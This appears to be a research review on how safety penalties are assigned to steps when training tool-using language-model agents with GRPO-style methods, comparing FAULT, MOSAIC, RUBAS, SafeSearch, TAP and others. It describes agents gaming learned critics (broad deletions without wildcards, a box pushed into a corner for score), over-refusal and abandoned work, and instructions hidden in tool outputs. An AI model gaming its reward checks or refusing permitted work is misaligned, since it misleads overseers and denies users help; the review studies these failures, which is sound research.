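Part of FAULT's gain probably comes from using more of the data. On ALFWorld, 95% of groups had a usable difference between attempts under FAULT, compared with 72% under GiGPO and 41% under GRPO, because FAULT's penalties can differ even when every attempt in a group fails.

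The team had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, mark the decisive error in 300 failed training episodes, then checked where each method put its largest penalty. FAULT's largest penalty was on that exact step in 82 episodes, and GiGPO's was in 21. GiGPO's largest penalty usually came several steps later. GRPO gives every step of an episode the same advantage, so its ranking of steps was close to random.

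This evaluation also relies on a judge. FAULT learned to find errors from one language model's readings of transcripts, and another language model scored the results by reading transcripts. If both models tend to blame a conspicuous later step, FAULT would score well for sharing that tendency. The quotation check doesn't prevent this, since it confirms only that the quoted words are in the transcript. It accepted 95.4% of the errors that GPT-5.6 Sol reported, including an average of 3.4 per successful episode. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's own diagnoses placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's answer only 48% of the time, short of the team's 60% target.

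FAULT's higher success rate on ALFWorld doesn't depend on the judge, so its penalties must be useful on the whole. But they could help by discouraging common bad habits, such as searching the same cupboard twice, without finding the step that decided a particular episode. Ding and colleagues have already run continuations from chosen points in ALFWorld episodes. Replay could settle the question here too, by running continuations from just before and just after the step each method penalises most, to see whether the chance of success dropped at that step.

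## Does finer assignment of penalties make trained agents safer?

Several groups have trained tool-using agents with safety rewards. Most still give each episode one score, spread evenly over its steps, but put more information into that score. One group also rewards individual actions, with mixed results.

### Judging whole episodes in more detail

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that compares whole episodes in pairs. The agent attempts each task four times, and a language model judges which episode in each of the six pairs is safer and more appropriate, or declares a tie. An episode gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie. The trainer adds terms for well-formed output and brevity to this score, then calculates GRPO advantages.

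Suppose four server episodes include one data loss, one bad edit that a dry run catches, and two correct edits. A simple harm check gives the episode with the data loss −1.73 and the other three +0.58. A judge that ranks the near miss below the two clean episodes gives scores of 0, 1, 2.5 and 2.5, which normalize to −1.41, −0.47, +0.94 and +0.94. The judge's scores penalize the bad edit even though no data were lost, but they also penalize every other step in that episode, including the dry run that prevented the loss.

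MOSAIC cut a 7-billion-parameter model's harm score on AgentHarm, a test with malicious requests, from 0.18 to 0.09. When the judge labelled each episode separately as appropriate or inappropriate, instead of comparing episodes in pairs, the score was 0.14. That difference could be chance, because six repeat runs of MOSAIC ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. Paired comparisons had a clearer advantage against malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, which succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 44% with separate labels.

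*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores each episode on four criteria: choice of tools, their arguments, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. Programs check nearly all the detailed requirements, and a judge model decides only whether the agent refused. The trainer combines the four scores into one number for GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average risk score over four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. The best alternative, a simpler rule-based reward, reached 24.2%. The score on a general test of tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

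Loye and colleagues also removed one criterion at a time:

| Criteria in training | Safety score | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Without final response | 72.1% | nearly unchanged |
| Without choice of tools | 78.4% | nearly unchanged |
| Without arguments | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| Without helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4% |

The bad server edit is an ordinary command with a bad argument, so the argument criterion is the most relevant. Yet removing that criterion made the agent look safer and less competent, so more detailed scoring doesn't always improve measured safety. The training episodes had at most four turns, so none had a long delay between mistake and harm.

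### SafeSearch and its reward for each query

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2026) assigns part of the safety reward to individual steps. Its agents answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia up to three times. When a request is harmful, the agent loses 1.5 points for an unsafe answer or earns 1 to 4 for a safe one, depending on its helpfulness. A language model also judges each search query. A safe query earns 1 point and an unsafe one loses 3.5, and the trainer multiplies these scores by 0.01 and reduces them slightly for later queries. In the same training run, the agent also earns a reward for answering ordinary questions correctly.

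The abstract reports that harmfulness fell by over 70% compared with an agent trained only to answer correctly. Averaged over the three sets of harmful requests, the reduction was 84% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 62% for the 3-billion-parameter one. These figures describe the complete method. The effect of the query reward appears in the ablations, here for the larger model:

| Reward in training | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers | Episodes with a search |
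|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 52.0% | 2.56 | 68.0% |
| Plus safety of the answer | 4.5% | 1.89 | 6.2% |
| Plus safety of the answer and queries | 7.4% | 1.99 | 21.4% |
| Plus safety and helpfulness of the answer | 14.5% | 2.48 | 33.8% |
| Full method, with the query reward | 8.5% | 2.66 | 11.7% |

The query reward reduced harm from 14.5% to 8.5% when the agent also earned points for helpfulness, but raised it from 4.5% to 7.4% when the agent did not. An agent can earn a net reward from searching only if at least 78% of its queries are safe. This may explain why the reward discouraged searching in an agent that searched often and encouraged it in one that had almost stopped. Zhan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the increase in harm, noting that the agent tended to refuse outright without the query reward.

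The effect is surprisingly large for such a small penalty. The penalty for an unsafe first query is 0.035 points, while the gap between an unsafe answer and the most helpful safe one is 5.5 points. Immediate feedback may be easy to learn from because little else affects it. However, MOSAIC's repeat runs show that training runs can differ considerably by chance.

Blocking unsafe queries in the agent trained only for correct answers reduced harm only slightly, from 52.0% to 48.8%. As in Grigorev's story about the blocked deletion command, filtering an action reduced harm much less than changing the agent's behaviour.

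SafeSearch offers limited guidance on delayed accidents. Its judge labels a query from its wording, without measuring whether the query made a harmful answer more likely. A judge that labelled server commands the same way could easily approve the bad edit.

### No controlled comparison of steps and episodes

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that compares a safety penalty on individual steps with the same penalty on whole episodes while keeping the tool-using agent and the rest of its training the same. The search was brief, so such a study may exist. SafeSearch is close to this comparison, but its query reward changes where the reward falls and also adds information from a judge.

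*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) compares warnings that identify the dangerous step with warnings that indicate only that the episode contained danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted small grid-world tasks, read the records of its attempts with any warnings, and rewrote its own instructions, while its parameters stayed fixed. With either kind of warning, it was triggering none by the end in the three environments compared. With the episode-level warnings, it took one extra round of attempts to get there in one environment and two in another.

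A capable model can therefore sometimes work out from whole-episode warnings which action to avoid. A policy-gradient update has no comparable reasoning step, so this result is weak evidence of how much step-level penalties would help it. The warnings also concerned actions that were dangerous immediately, so the model never had to trace a delayed harm back to the action that caused it.

Outside tool use, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model learned safety and helpfulness more easily when each part of its output had its own reward. With a single score, it was hard to show the model which goal applied to which part. But the separate rewards also had different purposes, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of finer placement either.

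### How normalising can cancel the weight on safety

An agent also has to do its job. A trainer can score an episode as its task reward minus a fixed weight $\lambda$ times the harm. Constrained training instead sets a limit on the harm rate and adjusts the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat g - \varepsilon),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

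Here $\hat g$ is the recent harm rate, $\varepsilon$ is the limit, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weight changes. The weight rises while the harm rate is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Both approaches assume that a larger weight makes the agent more careful, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can prevent this. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finishing the server cleanup, or 0.9 if it does a dry run first, because the dry run takes extra time. In a group of eight episodes, four end safely without a dry run, two end safely with one, and two finish the task but destroy data.

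| Episodes | Score with $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage | Score with $\lambda = 8$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 safe, no dry run | 1 | +0.65 | 1 | +0.59 |
| 2 safe, dry run | 0.9 | +0.42 | 0.9 | +0.56 |
| 2 harmed | 0 | −1.72 | −7 | −1.73 |

Multiplying the penalty's weight by eight barely changes the advantage of the harmed episodes, because the standard deviation grows almost as fast as the penalty. The larger weight does nearly remove the disadvantage of a dry run, but only in groups that contain harm.

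Now suppose that all eight episodes end safely and two include a dry run. Their rewards differ only by the 0.1 deducted for a dry run. After standardising, the two episodes with a dry run each get −1.73, the same penalty as data loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$. When harm is rare, most groups contain no harmful episodes, so most groups with any dry runs would train the agent to skip them.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) demonstrates the cancellation in a small vision-language model that answers single requests. For a harmful request, an answer with harm score $p$ gets a combined reward of $1-(1+\lambda)p$. The standard deviation of these rewards also contains the factor $1+\lambda$, so dividing by it cancels the factor exactly. In training, the multiplier $\lambda$ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. On average, 10.2% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared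 with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO without a limit.

One remedy is to subtract the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. In the server example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 8 then changes the harmed episodes' advantage from −0.73 to −5.98. Using this remedy and a corrected harm scorer, Han reduced harmful answers to 6.1%.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) propose another remedy in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They standardise the task reward and each type of harm separately, then apply the weights. In a driving simulator, this gave an overall score of 0.774 on real scenes, compared with 0.743 when they combined the rewards first. Han reduced harmful answers to 4.8% with the same approach. With either remedy, refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 2% in the larger test.

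Separate standardising can still exaggerate small differences. In the first server group, the task reward varies by only 0.1, but standardising enlarges that difference enough that the dry run and the data loss get the same advantage, −1.15, when $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 8$, the dry run gets +2.89 and the data loss −13.28. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

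The most relevant evidence on accidents comes from Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*. They trained agents on SafeTask, a set of harmless business requests in which a hidden hazard sometimes makes the direct approach dangerous. An agent can avoid the damage by checking first, but checking slightly reduces its reward. The table shows what share of the episodes containing a hazard ended in harm.

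| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Ordinary GRPO made every agent less safe, and an eightfold penalty left them all worse than before training. The limit on harm, which follows the work of Girgis and colleagues, helped little.

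TAP gives the worst episodes in a group most of the weight. If $z_i$ is an episode's standardised reward in a group of $N$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = 1 - N\,\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}$$

In groups without harm, the lowest-scoring episodes may be the careful ones. In the all-safe server group, this formula would give the dry run −2.89, lower than GRPO's −1.73. Dong and colleagues reduce this problem by placing the hazard in 40% of training episodes and reweighting the results to match its real frequency. TAP spreads one number evenly over each episode, so its gains did not come from finer attribution.

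### Blaming a useful step

The chance errors from spreading penalties uniformly cancel over many episodes, but a judge's errors may not. Suppose a judge wrongly blames the log reading at step 10 in half of all harmed server episodes, and the trainer gives that step −1 each time. With a harm rate of 20%, reading the log gets an average penalty of −0.1. If the judge never blames the agent for not reading the log, the agent will learn to stop reading it, and more data will reinforce that behavior.

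None of these safety-training studies reports how often its penalties fall on the wrong step. Even TWICE, which replays decisions with matched randomness, gave the wrong sign to 6.9% of decisions with a noticeable effect, in training for correct answers rather than safety.

Gallego simulated wrong attribution by adding false warnings to harmless steps. When half of these steps triggered a warning, average safety performance fell by 15%. Performance was unaffected in two of the five environments but fell by 59% in another. The model often ignored inconsistent warnings. For example, one of its rules required a warning in at least two episodes for the same action in the same place. This would filter out random errors but not a mistake that a judge makes every time.

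Studies of task success also show that feedback on single steps can hurt performance. According to *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), an earlier method called ToRL performed worse when it penalised execution errors along the way. *TIER* (2026) found that rewards for following a reference solution failed on longer chains of tool calls because they penalised valid alternatives. Safety training that penalises every departure from one recorded safe episode could likewise penalise safe alternatives.

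To catch consistent errors, a trainer can replay a sample of the steps that receive the largest penalties and remove the penalty from any step that doesn't raise the probability of harm. This takes far less compute than replaying every episode.

### Avoiding a whole class of useful actions

Penalising the right step can also have side effects. The correct and faulty server edits may begin with the same words and differ only in the deletion pattern. With exact advantages, the shared beginning receives an average advantage of 0.25 × (−0.6) + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0. If the trainer penalises faulty edits but gives correct ones no credit, the average is −0.15, and the agent may learn to avoid configuration edits altogether.

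Giving correct edits their +0.2 fixes this imbalance, but the trainer also has to include the task reward, just as when comparing forks. Otherwise, abandoning the task would earn the same +0.2 as a correct edit.

SafeSearch shows a similar effect. With a safety reward for the final answer but no reward for helpfulness or queries, the agent searched in only 6.2% of episodes with harmful requests, and its safe answers were much less helpful. Its accuracy on two sets of ordinary questions stayed within three points of the full method's, probably because training also rewarded correct answers to such questions. On a third, smaller set, accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.3%.

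Coarse rewards can also make a system too cautious. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a defence that filters dangerous tools before an agent uses them. Replacing its detailed reward with a sparse yes-or-no one left the harm score at 0.19 but lowered the score on harmless requests from 0.69 to 0.59.

In MOSAIC, the effect of whole-episode comparison on caution varied by model. One model's refusal rate on harmless AgentHarm tasks rose from 13% to 23%. Another model's rate fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. A trainer has to measure refusals and task completion along with harm.

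In TAP, refusing a task or failing to finish it also earns a low score, so an agent can't escape the penalty by doing nothing. TAP's agents completed at least 94% of the episodes without a hazard on SafeTask. In one test from the smaller CAPE-Bench comparison, the 8-billion-parameter agent learned to ask permission almost every time, which eliminated violations but required one extra call.

### Satisfying the critic without avoiding harm

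An agent that trains against a learned critic may find actions that score well but are still dangerous. For example, a critic of server commands might detect a broad deletion pattern only when it contains a wildcard, a symbol that matches any text. The agent could then learn to write equally broad patterns without wildcards, and its average score from the critic would improve while it continued to delete customer data.

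Safety training for tool-using agents has produced little direct evidence that finer assignment of penalties makes them safer. Loye and colleagues added a penalty of 0.6 for an empty reasoning trace, to keep agents from skipping their reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. They also trained agents with a reward from a guard model. One of these agents had an average risk score of 20.7%, better than the 28.2% for RUBAS, but scored zero on ordinary tool use, which a developer looking only at the safety scores would have missed. The agent may not have been exploiting the guard, since a rule-based reward that gave credit for tool calls on harmless tasks caused the same failure in the same agent model.

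Gallego gives a clearer example, using a visible score instead of a learned critic. Agents that saw only the visible reward pushed a box into a corner, where it got permanently stuck. This shorter route raised the visible score from 43 to 45 but lowered the hidden safety score from 43 to 35.

A critic can also misdirect constrained training without the agent exploiting it. If the critic's estimate of the harm rate has bias $b$, the multiplier can settle where the true rate is $\varepsilon - b$. With a limit $\varepsilon$ of 1% and a critic that underestimates the rate by five percentage points, the agent can settle at a true rate of 6%. Han tested this by distorting a scorer's values without changing their order. When the scorer underestimated harm, the multiplier fell to zero, and about 12% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the original scorer.

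The most direct protection is to keep the actual harm check in the reward and to test the agent with a different check. Han tested results with a judge that never supplied rewards, then had a person label 200 answers. The trainer can also make the critic's step scores add up to the outcome, as RCI does, so that a harm the critic misses still lowers the total reward. Neither measure helps if the final check misses the harm too. The small TRACES training study, for instance, relied on another model's ratings and carried out no actions.

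### When the blame becomes outdated

Because blame depends on the current policy, a correct penalty can become wrong as the agent learns. Suppose the server agent learns to do a dry run 90% of the time instead of 20%. A trainer who kept the original penalties would punish the edit eight times as much as they should, and the direct run less than a quarter as much.

The results of RUBAS are consistent with this problem but don't isolate it. Loye and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on preferred and rejected episodes that the original model had produced. The average risk score fell to 37.6%, and tool-use performance dropped to 60.7%. When the trainer instead scored fresh episodes during training, the risk score fell to 15.9%. Loye and colleagues suggest that the fixed examples no longer matched the agent as it changed, but the two methods also used different training algorithms.

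Han found that the harm scorer's error shifted as the policy learned, although its error in detecting refusals stayed nearly constant. He therefore corrected the scorer with labels from several stages of an earlier training run, not just from the initial model. For step penalties, a trainer can fork fresh episodes at regular intervals and retrain the critic on the results.

### Why trainers keep the evenly spread term

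GiGPO, HCAPO and TWICE all add a step-level term to GRPO's number for the whole episode. In simplified form, the advantage is

$$A_t = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega A^{\text{step}}_t$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step-level term. One reason for keeping the episode term is coverage, because steps with no fork or matching state would otherwise provide no training signal.

The episode term also protects against missed causes. Suppose a judge always assigns the penalty to the direct run at step 17 and never to the bad edit. With step penalties alone, the agent would never learn to edit more carefully. The episode term still gives the bad edit an average advantage of −0.6 before division, so the agent can learn, though slowly.

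Protection against false blame is weaker. If a judge wrongly penalises dry runs by 0.1, the episode term can correct the error because a dry run lowers the harm probability from 0.2 to zero, averaged over good and bad edits. The two terms then sum to 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1. But if the judge wrongly penalises an irrelevant log reading by 0.1, the episode term averages zero, so the penalty remains. The agent will keep reading logs only if doing so helps with the task.

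Keeping the episode term also keeps its noise, so the weights of the reward terms matter. SafeSearch uses a mixed reward, although it estimates advantages with a critic instead of spreading the final score evenly. When Zhan and colleagues varied the weight of the query reward, every positive weight they tried led to less harm and more helpful safe answers than a weight of zero. Accuracy on ordinary questions became less stable as the weight grew.
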